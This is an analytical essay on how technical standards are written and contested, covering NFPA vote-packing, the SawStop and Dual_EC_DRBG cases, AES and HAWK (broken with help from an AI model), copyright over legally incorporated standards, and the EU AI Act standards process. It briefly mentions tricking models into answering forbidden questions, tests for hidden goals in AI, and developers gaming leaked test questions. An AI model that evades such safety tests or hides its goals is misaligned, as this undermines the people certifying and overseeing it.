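The steel companies had broken none of NFPA's rules, and NFPA's board rejected an appeal. The plastic manufacturer sued, and according to Judge Lumbard's opinion for the appeals court, the jury awarded $3.8 million before the automatic tripling under competition law. American law lets companies lobby the government even when their aim is to hurt a competitor, and Allied Tube argued that this immunity protected it because lobbying NFPA was in effect lobbying the states that copied its code.

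In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because NFPA is a private association whose members include competitors with an incentive to restrain trade. Following the association's rules was no defence if those rules lacked safeguards against biased voting. The decision covers harm that a standard causes through its own influence on the market, for example when insurers and testing laboratories rely on it. Companies can still claim immunity for harm that results when a government writes the standard into law.

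NFPA now makes this tactic harder. Only people who have been members for 180 days may vote, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas…(well, not this time)*. Some amendments passed at the meeting also go to a further ballot, and anyone dissatisfied with a result has 20 days to appeal, as NFPA's *2026 Technical Meeting Voting Results* (2026) explains.

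NFPA's Standards Council can also overturn the members' vote. It did so in 2025 in a dispute over thin copper-clad aluminium wire, which the expert panel had approved twice. In the forum post *High drama at the NFPA. 14 AWG Copper Clad Aluminum Conductors*, brycenesbitt quotes the council's finding that opponents had submitted no test data to contradict the panel's research. The council dismissed claims that anyone had rigged the vote, but still allowed the wire.

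Industry groups still organise voters. NFSA has more than 90 members and staff on NFPA's committees, and its *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026) gave sprinkler companies a list of recommended votes for the June meeting. At that meeting, an amendment to the fuel gas code passed by 117 votes to 116. With margins that small, a trade association that plans six months ahead can still decide the outcome. Some of this activity is useful because sprinkler companies have relevant expertise, and a ban on organised voting would be hard to enforce.

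The same tactic can work inside the national bodies that vote at ISO. In 2007 about two dozen companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted on Microsoft's document format. The Swedish body later cancelled the result because one company had voted twice.

Competition law gives weak protection against a standard that is too lax. Hydrolevel and the plastic manufacturer both sued because a standard shut them out of a market. If every large AI developer supported the same lenient safety standard, it might not exclude any competitor, and people later harmed by an unsafe system would not normally have a competition claim.

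### The seat belt and the table saw

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt that the company introduced in 1959. Volvo patented the belt but let other carmakers use it for free. Popular accounts often credit this decision with saving huge numbers of lives.

The free licence removed an obstacle, but it didn't put belts in most cars or make people wear them. American regulators required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but only about one driver in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s. Use rose after states began to require it, and eventually reached about 90%. Carmakers might also have managed without Volvo's patent, since two American inventors had already patented another three-point belt in 1955.

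SawStop's brake for table saws, which Stephen Gass invented in 1999, took the opposite route. The saw sends a small electrical signal through the blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a spring pushes an aluminium block into the teeth. This stops the blade in about five milliseconds, so the user gets a nick instead of losing a finger.

Gass offered the invention to the big saw manufacturers for a royalty of up to about 8% of the wholesale price, but none of them put it into production. They objected to the royalty and to the cost of redesigning their saws. Gass and two partners started making saws themselves, and in April 2003 they asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this kind of protection on all table saws. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the commission did not open a rulemaking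 until 2011. It proposed a rule in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023.

The proposed safety rule for table saws limited how deeply a spinning blade could cut a test probe, to 3.5 millimetres, without specifying a technology. Bosch had developed a saw that met the same need by dropping the blade below the table, but SawStop sued for patent infringement, and a US trade agency barred the saw from import in 2017. The rule would therefore have favoured SawStop despite its neutral wording. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up an important patent if the rule took effect, though it held others.

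CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule and formally withdrew it on 29 September (CPSC, 2025). Any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal. CPSC later listed among its achievements that it had prevented a "would-be table saw monopoly" by a foreign patent owner. SawStop has belonged to a German company since 2017.

The patent objection was reasonable, as Bosch's experience shows, but it was a reason to secure licences as well as a reason to abandon the proposed rule. The National Consumers League estimates that table-saw blades injure 54,850 Americans a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost of more than $4 billion. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* reports these figures and the league's criticism of the FTC, which had recommended rolling back the proposed rule.

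Volvo could afford to let other carmakers use its seat belt design for free because it earned its money from cars. Gass at first had only his patents to sell, and he might not have developed the saw brake without the prospect of royalties. A government that wants to require a patented AI safety method could buy the patent or insist on a free licence before it starts writing the rule. Waiting gives the patent owner more bargaining power and opponents a good argument against the rule.

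### An open competition and a suspect design

Security standards carry an additional risk because whoever writes one may want to be able to break it. NIST handled this risk well with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and badly with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator.

In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to propose a replacement for its ageing encryption standard. Designers had to explain their choices and agree to license their method free of charge worldwide if it won. NIST accepted 15 candidates, published them and asked cryptographers to attack them. It cut the list to five in 1999, chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000, and published the new standard in November 2001.

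Rivalry between sponsors, which often slows a standards committee, helped here. Each team had a reason to look for flaws in its rivals' designs, and others could check any successful attack. Free licensing meant no team stood to collect royalties by holding out. NIST made the final choice, so no team could block the result.

AES has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, sped up an attack on a reduced version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. That version has only seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, and the attack is still far from practical.

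The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and also spies on foreign ones. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. ISO adopted the generator in 2005, and NIST followed in 2006.

The generator uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the digits of s·Q, then uses s·P to make the next secret number. Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = d·Q. That person can multiply the output by d:

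d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P

An attacker who knows d can calculate the next secret number and everything the generator produces afterwards. Each output omits 16 bits, but the attacker needs to try only 65,536 possibilities to fill them in. The NSA had supplied the points P and Q. Although working out d from them is practically impossible, whoever supplies the points can easily choose d first and calculate a matching pair.

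Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out publicly in 2007, but NIST left the generator in its standard. It advised people to stop using the generator only after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents in September 2013, and removed it from a draft revision of the standard in 2014. Nobody has proved that the NSA knew d, but an attack in 2012 showed that the danger was real. Intruders got into the code of Juniper, a maker of network equipment, and replaced the Q in its version of the generator with another one.

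Suppliers had reasons to include the design even though it was slow and suspicious. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of RSA's products. Government certification gave suppliers another reason. OpenSSL, a widely used software package, contained a certified version of the design with a bug that stopped it from working at all. Nobody noticed the bug until December 2013, so apparently no OpenSSL user had ever turned the design on.

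Formal approval at ISO and NIST did not prevent any of this. Public critics identified the weakness within about a year of NIST's decision, but no rule required NIST to respond to them. NIST also relied heavily on the NSA's expertise, and outside reviewers later advised it to hire more cryptographers. AI safety institutes that depend on developers for technical knowledge are in a similar position.

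A competition like the one for AES would best suit AI safety methods whose failures researchers can clearly demonstrate. Researchers can prove that they have removed a watermark or tricked a model into answering a forbidden question, but they cannot yet show as clearly that a test for hidden goals has missed one.

### How patents steered the choice of encryption

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a longer message needs a method for applying it repeatedly, called a mode. A good mode also detects tampering. In 2001 the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published a mode called OCB that encrypted a message and protected it against tampering in a single pass. Rogaway had applied for patents on it, and IBM and another group of inventors claimed patents on similar ideas.

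The committee working on better security for Wi-Fi first planned to use OCB, a patented encryption mode. Because of the patents, three cryptographers designed a free alternative, CCM, and the committee required CCM instead. CCM runs AES about twice for each block, so a 1,500-byte packet, which contains 94 blocks, takes nearly 190 runs of AES, compared with about 96 for OCB. Wi-Fi manufacturers built the slower method into their chips, and another unpatented mode, GCM, later became the usual choice on the web.

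Rogaway offered free licences for open-source implementations of his encryption mode, OCB, in 2013 and gave up the patents in 2021, but by then the free alternatives CCM and GCM were widely used. Royalties on OCB would have had to be very low to compete with a free method that was good enough. Users of AI safety tests will often have good enough free alternatives too, so an owner who plans to charge for a test may lose the chance to make it the standard.

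NIST had less freedom to avoid patents when it chose encryption to resist quantum computers, which may one day break most older methods of exchanging keys. In July 2022 it selected Kyber, although outside researchers held patents that might cover it. NIST said it might choose a competitor, NTRU, if it could not complete licence agreements by the end of the year. It got the agreements, and in 2024 it published a revised version of Kyber as ML-KEM.

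NIST's bargaining position was strong because it had a usable alternative and had not yet committed itself. But the licences cover only the method as NIST standardised it, so someone who wants to repair or improve the design may need permission again.

### HAWK and the problem of replacing a standard

NIST also wanted more choices for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It asked for new designs in 2022. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) named the nine designs still under consideration. One was HAWK, whose security depended on lattices, regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

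Two months later, HAWK's designers withdrew it after Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unnoticed symmetry in its lattice. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher supervising it was not a specialist in the field. For the smaller of HAWK's two proposed versions, the attack cut the estimated work needed to forge signatures from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps, a factor of about four trillion. Forgery is still impractical, but the attack eliminated the safety margin. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack, because doubling the key size would have made it uncompetitive.

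The designers had known of the attack since June, so their decision took weeks rather than a day, which is still very fast for a standards process. They had no products to protect, and nobody was using HAWK. They could also test the finding, because Anthropic released code that broke a small practice version in under four hours on one large server.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said other researchers had come very close to a successful attack three or four times, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. AI may therefore have brought HAWK's failure forward only slightly. But Anthropic's researchers could repeat the exercise on many other designs, and checking the results may become the slow part. Two of the researchers needed nearly a month to become confident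 in the AES attack that the model had found in about a week.

Replacing a standard already in use is much harder, as two separate findings showed at the end of 2026. The first concerned lattices, which also underlie ML-KEM and NIST's new signature standard, ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack that would need far more computation than the best earlier ones. CIRG expected the attack to improve but recommended continuing the move to the new standards, since quantum computers could break the old standards far more easily.

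The second finding concerned encryption used on the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying this encryption while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first, and did not disclose their methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to replace their own encryption in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

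They could promise this because the replacement already existed. NIST had asked for post-quantum designs in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. If it had started only after the weaknesses of 2026 and taken the same eight years, the new standards would have arrived in 2034.

Most of the work of installing a standard remains after the standard is finished. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the American government had already moved the deadline for federal agencies to switch from 2035 to 2030. The NSA told operators of national security systems to list where they use the old encryption and to identify equipment that nobody can update. Anthropic and OpenAI have the money and engineers to move quickly, but a hospital may depend on devices whose manufacturer no longer exists. The two companies' 2027 date is still only a plan.

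Keeping an attack secret gives defenders time, but it also makes the request for haste harder to judge. Most users have to trust two AI companies and the government, including the NSA, which supplied Dual_EC_DRBG. The replacement standards are easier to trust because researchers around the world have spent years publicly trying to break them.

CIRG recommended three precautions: designing systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and standardising more kinds of encryption even if some are less efficient. The signature competition shows how easily variety can shrink. HAWK was its only lattice design, and four of the eight remaining candidates belong to one other family.

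Writers of AI safety standards could take the same precautions with tests. They could list approved tests separately from the main standard, so that a test can be replaced without reopening the whole standard, and require developers to pass at least two tests that work in different ways. They would also have to pay for spare tests before anyone needs them. If the questions in the only approved test leak, developers can keep getting good scores, and the certificates based on them, until a replacement is ready.

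## Court rulings on who may read and copy a standard

Many standards bodies sell the text of their standards to cover part of the cost of writing and updating them. This becomes controversial when a law relies on a standard, because people may then have to pay a private organisation to find out what the law requires of them. Since 2023, courts in Europe and the United States have mostly ruled in favour of readers, but they have not abolished the standards bodies' copyright.

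### How standards bodies pay for their work

Standards bodies rarely pay the experts who draft their documents, but they pay staff to organise committees, edit drafts and run votes. ASTM International, an American non-profit that writes standards for steel, aluminium and many other materials, gets roughly 70% of its revenue from selling standards, according to LawSites' *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026).

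CEN seems to depend on sales much less. *Is it really all about the money?* (Kanevskaia, 2024) cites earlier research which found that harmonised standards bring in only about 4.6% of CEN's financing. But CEN's national members sell the standards, so a loss of sales would affect them first. The German member, DIN, charges €182 for ISO/IEC TS 4213. At that price, a company that needed ten AI standards would pay €1,820, and would have to buy new copies after each revision.

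Standards bodies that give their standards away rely on other sources of money. American taxpayers fund NIST, and member organisations pay fees to the W3C. The IETF relies on meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, a non-profit that earns most of its income from .org web addresses. ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, publishes its documents free but keeps the copyright. Many of its members earn royalties from patents on mobile networks, so they have good reason to fund standards that anyone can read. Few companies have a similar reason to fund a standard on AI risk management.

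### The European rulings

The European cases began with a dispute between James Elliott Construction and its supplier, Irish Asphalt. The builder had used Irish Asphalt's crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because a mineral made the rock swell. The companies disagreed about whether the rock met a standard based on a European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the European standard. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard has legal effects and therefore forms part of EU law.

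Charging people to read a standard is hard to justify if the standard is part of the law. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, used the EU's law on access to official documents to ask the European Commission for four CEN standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. That law lets the Commission refuse a request if disclosure would harm somebody's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission refused, and in 2021 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal.

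The Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024. Companies may in principle ignore a harmonised standard, but the judges noted that proving compliance another way is often difficult and expensive. The standard also affects people who never chose to use it. Someone who believes a toy is dangerous, for example, may need to read the standard to show that the toy fails it or that the standard itself is inadequate. The judges concluded that the rule of law requires free access to such standards and that this was an overriding public interest.

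Advocate General Medina, the Court of Justice's adviser on the case, had suggested going further and ending copyright protection for harmonised standards. The judges did not rule on copyright or specify who should provide access and how. Anyone given access to a standard can read it, but may still need permission to republish it.

National standards bodies responded by setting up online platforms, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*. The Swedish body's *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards* gives registered users a read-only text for their own information. This is enough for a parent or journalist checking one requirement, but less useful to a researcher who wants to use software to compare fifty standards or a critic who wants to publish an annotated copy.

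Kanevskaia expects the ruling to affect all harmonised standards, although the case concerned only four. If it does, it will cover standards that support the AI Act once the Commission cites them in the Official Journal. The ruling does not help someone read ISO/IEC 42001 just because a company advertises a certificate for it.

### The challenge from ISO and IEC

Many European standards reproduce texts that ISO or IEC sell worldwide, so free access to a European standard can mean free access to the ISO or IEC text. On 27 September 2024 the European Commission decided to release some ISO and IEC standards to people who had requested them. ISO and IEC sued in December (Case T-631/24), and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) sets out their arguments.

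ISO and IEC mainly argue that the March 2024 ruling covered only European harmonised standards, and that the Commission never considered whether the public interest in disclosing international standards was equally strong. They also argue that disclosure could harm international relations. World Trade Organization agreements rely on ISO and IEC standards to reduce trade barriers, and the two organisations say that governments don't expect them to do this work for free.

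Other arguments concern property. ISO and IEC say the Commission copied their work without permission or fair compensation, and did more damage than necessary by offering the standards to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law. They also say it should have consulted them first.

The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet, but a Court of Justice judgment in another case has since weakened one of these arguments and strengthened another. That case concerned an EU directive that limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted filter cigarettes withdrawn from sale. It argued that the ISO method did not adequately account for smokers blocking part of the filter when they hold a cigarette, and a court in Rotterdam agreed.

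The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) summarises the judgment of 21 April, which held that people must have free access to ISO standards that the directive makes mandatory, and that the EU must bear the cost, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the text. ISO and IEC will therefore find it harder to argue that international standards are a separate matter, at least where EU law imposes them. But the ruling strengthens their demand for compensation. Their complaint about worldwide access also has some merit, because a company in Brazil could use an EU request to avoid paying for a standard it needs at home.

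The foundation won its argument about access, but it failed to get the smoke measured in a different way, which was why it had gone to court. The judges held that it could not insist on another method because it had in fact seen the ISO standards. Critics of an AI safety test could similarly read the test method and discover that it misses an important danger, but still have to persuade a committee or a legislature to change it.

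CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling because it left copyright untouched. They reacted similarly in 2024. Who pays may change again, since the Commission proposed a reform of European standardisation in October 2026.

### The American rulings

American governments often write a standard into law by naming it without reproducing its text, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. This saves legislators time and money, but a builder can then break a rule available only from a private publisher. The American cases are about whether other people may copy the standard, so they deal with copyright directly. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes four early appeals with conflicting results.

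| Decision | What someone wanted to copy or use freely | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First Circuit, 1980 | A building code adopted by Massachusetts | Copying probably allowed, though not a final ruling |
| Second Circuit, 1994 | Used-car values named in state insurance rules | Copyright survived |
| Ninth Circuit, 1997 | Medical procedure codes required by a federal agency | Copyright survived |
| Fifth Circuit, 2002 | Building codes adopted by two Texas towns | The codes, as law, entered the public domain |

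In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not claim copyright in the official notes to its own laws. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "no one can own the law", but the rule he applied depended on who wrote the text. It bars legislators from holding copyright in what they write as part of their duties, and a private standards body is not a legislature. Since then, most courts have accepted that standards bodies keep their copyright and have asked whether the copying was "fair use", which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

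In the leading case, ASTM, the fire-safety body NFPA and others sued Public.Resource.Org, which later brought the European case, in 2013 for posting their standards online. A trial judge found fair use for 184 of the 217 standards in dispute, including every one whose exact text the government had incorporated into law. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in 2023, holding that non-commercial publication of standards in the form incorporated into law is fair use.

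That case also produced some of the best evidence on what happens when standards become free. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years, but the standards bodies had no economic analysis showing that this had lost them money. The judges observed that ASTM's sales had risen in that time. NFPA's had fallen recently, but they normally rose and fell with its publishing cycle. This is reassuring but far from conclusive, because ASTM might have sold even more without the free copies, and many professional buyers may not have known about the site or trusted it.

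Lawsuits against UpCodes, a company founded in 2016, raised the harder question of whether a company may copy standards for profit. UpCodes runs a searchable library of building codes that anyone with an account can read free, and charges for extra features such as bookmarks and AI tools. Standards bodies sued it several times, with mixed results. In NFPA's case, the judge called UpCodes's use of the standards at most "minimally transformative" and declined to rule that it was fair. The parties settled before trial.

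ASTM sued after UpCodes posted ten of its standards for steel and aluminium. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, refused to order their removal while the case continues. The judges considered four questions, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises:

- **Purpose.** ASTM publishes standards to describe good practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law requires. The judges considered this a new purpose even though UpCodes had changed nothing in the text.
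- **Type of work.** Standards are factual, and once they become law they receive even less copyright protection.
- **Amount copied.** UpCodes copied everything, but the building code had incorporated the ten standards in full.
- **Harm to sales.** The free copies could replace paid ones, but ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and the effect on sales of the newer versions was unclear.

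The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* that the judges confused UpCodes's stated mission with its actual use of the standards. The criticism has some merit, because an engineer who opens either ASTM's copy or UpCodes's probably wants to know how strong the steel must be. The judges' distinction between the purposes of the two copies is more convincing for old versions, which people need mainly because a law still refers to them.

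The judges had no figures on how much of ASTM's revenue comes from incorporated standards, although the argument about harm depends on that share. Suppose free copies halved sales of those standards. ASTM would lose 3.5% of its total revenue if they account for a tenth of its sales, and 21% if they account for six-tenths. The larger loss might well force ASTM to cut back its work. The judges acknowledged that a large loss could discourage ASTM from updating its standards and so endanger public safety, but they left the question for later in the case.

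These decisions probably cover few AI safety standards so far, because they apply only to standards that have become part of a law. Governments can also mention a standard without requiring anyone to follow it. For example, Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of several frameworks for judging a company's risk management. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. distinguished standards that define people's legal duties from those that serve only as references, and the case for free copying is weaker for standards that serve only as references.

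### The Pro Codes bill

Supporters of copyright have asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes bill, which would let a standard keep its copyright after a government incorporated it into law, provided the standards body put the incorporated text online for free. The body could require readers to open an account, and it would not have to let them print or download the text. Anyone who claimed that the body had broken these conditions would have to prove it.

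The bill failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in a House vote in July 2024. House members reintroduced it in 2025, and four senators introduced a Senate version on 19 March 2026. Congress Docket's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee that day. A House committee held a hearing in April.

Both a digital-rights group and a standards developer oppose the bill. EFF (2026) says the bill would make it harder for workers, small businesses, researchers and journalists to use and criticise the law. ASME (2026), which writes the boiler code, told the House committee that the bill would force non-profit organisations to give away their work. Its general counsel, Delli Venneri, testified that a single rule would favour some business models over others.

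Delli Venneri's point helps explain why standards bodies disagree about the bill. NFPA supports the bill and already lets people read its standards online for free, so the new duty would require little change. A body that charges for every view would have to change its business. The bill might not end the lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill doesn't address fair use, so Public.Resource.Org and UpCodes could keep making the arguments that have won in court.

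### Weighing free access against lost income

The case for free access is strongest when people have little choice about following a standard or need to read it to challenge someone else's product. A small AI developer may need to read several standards to find out which one applies. A hospital buying an AI system may want to see what a certificate covers, and a researcher may want to check whether the required tests measure anything useful. Free access mostly helps people like these, who have less influence in the committees that write standards.

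EFF argues that copyright is unnecessary as an incentive because volunteers and government employees do most of the drafting. That is true, but EFF overlooks the staff who run the process. The International Center for Law & Economics' *PRO Codes Act* warns that compulsory free publication would reduce investment in technical expertise. Companies pay most of the experts, however, so a standards body that lost income would probably cut staff and services before it lost those experts. Such cuts could still do harm, particularly if they ended travel support for charities and universities or left nobody to organise revisions.

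The source of the money that replaces sales revenue can also influence a standards body's decisions. A body that relied on fees from its largest members might hesitate to adopt a rule that would drive one of them away. A body funded by the government might defer to it, as NIST deferred to the NSA over encryption. But a body that relies on sales also has an interest in getting its standards written into law and in issuing new editions often.

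As a compromise, governments could pay when they incorporate a standard into law. The Congressional Research Service describes a system in which incorporation would reduce or end the copyright and the government would pay a set royalty. The Court of Justice reached a similar position in the cigarette case by making the EU responsible for the cost of access. Government payment seems fairer than charging whoever needs to read the rule, though a fixed payment for each standard would give standards bodies another reason to lobby for incorporation. An annual grant that did not depend on the number of standards incorporated would avoid that problem.

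ISO and IEC could also respond to free access by refusing to let European bodies adopt their texts. IBF Solutions, which sells software for product-safety compliance, warns in a separate article that European and international standards could then drift apart. AI developers might have to satisfy two different standards on the same subject. Refusing would also hurt ISO and IEC, because European companies would have less reason to buy international standards or help write them. ISO and IEC would therefore more plausibly threaten refusal to get compensation than adopt it as a permanent policy.

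The standards bodies' business is already changing. ANSI (2026), which coordinates the American standards system, said in May that recent rulings had "moved decisively" toward limiting copyright protection for incorporated standards, and urged its members to review how they earn money. Evidence from Europe is still thin, because the national platforms are recent and there seem to be no public figures on how many people use them or how much sales have fallen. Standards bodies could settle much of the argument by publishing each standard's sales for the years before and after it became free to read.

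These cases did not involve AI test questions, which need to stay secret. If a harmonised standard contained the questions, the European rulings might require their release. A committee could avoid this by describing only the method in the standard and leaving the questions with an independent laboratory.

Free access to a finished standard also comes too late for anyone who wanted to influence it. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has dealt with one about the committee writing standards for the AI Act. The complainant wanted to know which transparency rules applied to CEN and CENELEC and how diverse the committee's experts were, and in May 2025 asked the Commission for documents.

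## The European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the largest test so far of using technical standards to put an AI law into practice. Companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure, will have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has to supply much of the detail.

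Some of that detail involves value judgements. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. Measuring the gap of four percentage points doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. Standards for toys or crushed rock rarely raise questions like this, so for AI standards it matters more who sits on the committee and how much of its work outsiders can see.

### From a request to a presumption of conformity

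The European Commission starts the process by sending CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which names the parts of a law that the standards should cover. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, dataset quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

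National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts in JTC 21's working groups. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where the national bodies vote on it and anyone can send comments through them. JTC 21 normally revises the text in response to the comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

A company that follows a published standard gets a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the Official Journal. An authority that doubts the company's system then has to prove that the system breaks the law. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that an annex matches to the standard's clauses, so a company that follows a cited standard on record keeping gets no presumption that its system is accurate.

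The European Commission has often relied on outside consultants to review standards, but it told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that its own staff would review the AI standards. They will use an existing checklist, whose criteria include whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether the tests are reproducible, and whether the requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. That last criterion suits a standard for toys better than one for quality management systems, which is meant to set requirements for the company. Reviewers can judge from the text whether a test is reproducible, but they would need experimental evidence to know whether passing it makes a system safer.

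Even after citation, an EU government or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, could satisfy the Act's rules on quality management, and concluded that the two differed too much in their aims and in how they define "risk". ISO management standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people. For example, a bank whose AI wrongly refuses loans to members of a small minority may lose very little business, but the applicants are still harmed. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with the Act in asking companies to consider effects on individuals, but the Commission requested a new European standard, which became EN 18286.

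### A timetable that slipped

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | Commission staff review all the drafts and find gaps |
| Mid-2025 | The Commission replaces its request and sets a new deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming to finish by the end of 2026 |
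| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| May 2026 | The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is at public enquiry |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286 on quality management |
| December 2027 | The duties begin for listed uses, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | The duties begin for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws |

The first deadline was unrealistic. It allowed less than two years, and the Commission set it before lawmakers had agreed on the text of the Act. The Commission estimates that European standards take six years on average. EN 18286 came out 15 months after the first deadline and 38 months after the first request, which is quick if the six-year average also counts from the request.

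The second deadline fell in August 2026, the same month the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if CEN and CENELEC had met it, the Commission would have had no time to review the standards and companies no time to apply them.

JTC 21 explained the delay in a presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), citing the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. These reasons are plausible. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, the Commission reviewed the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together, which one might expect from a large committee with many newcomers.

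Commercial conflict may also have slowed JTC 21. Simcoe attributed a little under half of the IETF's slowdown to it. Nobody can repeat that analysis for JTC 21 without its drafts and discussions, which CEN and CENELEC keep confidential.

### The October 2025 shortcut

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for information and final comments before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, JTC 21 would skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

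ISO also lets committees skip the final vote, but only when the enquiry draft needs no technical changes. Under the October measures, CEN and CENELEC can publish a text without fixing a technical fault that a commenter has pointed out.

Suppose a national body supports a draft but notices that one of its tests misses an obvious kind of failure. Normally it could vote yes, explain the problem, and check before the formal vote whether JTC 21 had corrected the test. Now it has to accept the faulty test for the time being or vote against the whole standard. If enough bodies vote no, the shortcut will add more time than it saves.

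If the Commission cited the standard without noticing the fault, a company could pass the faulty test and get a presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaced the standard. The October measures make the Commission's review more important than usual, because it may be the last chance to stop a test known to be faulty from becoming an accepted way to comply.

The drafting group may have concentrated influence. A company with three experts in a working group of 60 has 5% of the seats, but if two of them join a drafting group of ten, it has 20% of the seats there. Seats are only a rough guide to influence in a committee that works by consensus. Still, whoever writes a draft chooses its structure and default tests, and later commenters mostly react to those choices. Limiting the group to experts who were already active also favoured organisations that could afford to take part from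 the start.

The measures are defensible, since a few experienced drafters can usually produce a clearer text than a crowd, and CEN and CENELEC kept the public enquiry open to everyone. They also consulted the four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, though the announcement doesn't say whether those organisations agreed.

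Three months earlier, CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping the Future* (2025) had argued that faster procedures must not reduce quality, inclusiveness or trust. The two organisations describe the October measures as temporary and say that JTC 21 will start preparing the next versions immediately after publication. They could make that promise easier to check by publishing the postponed comments with a date for answering each one.

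### What EN 18286 changes

EN 18286 specifies how companies that provide AI systems should set up, run and maintain a quality management system. It covers responsibilities, documentation and control of AI systems throughout their life. The standards on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity will probably have more effect on what the systems do, so CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says that EN 18286 "changes everything".

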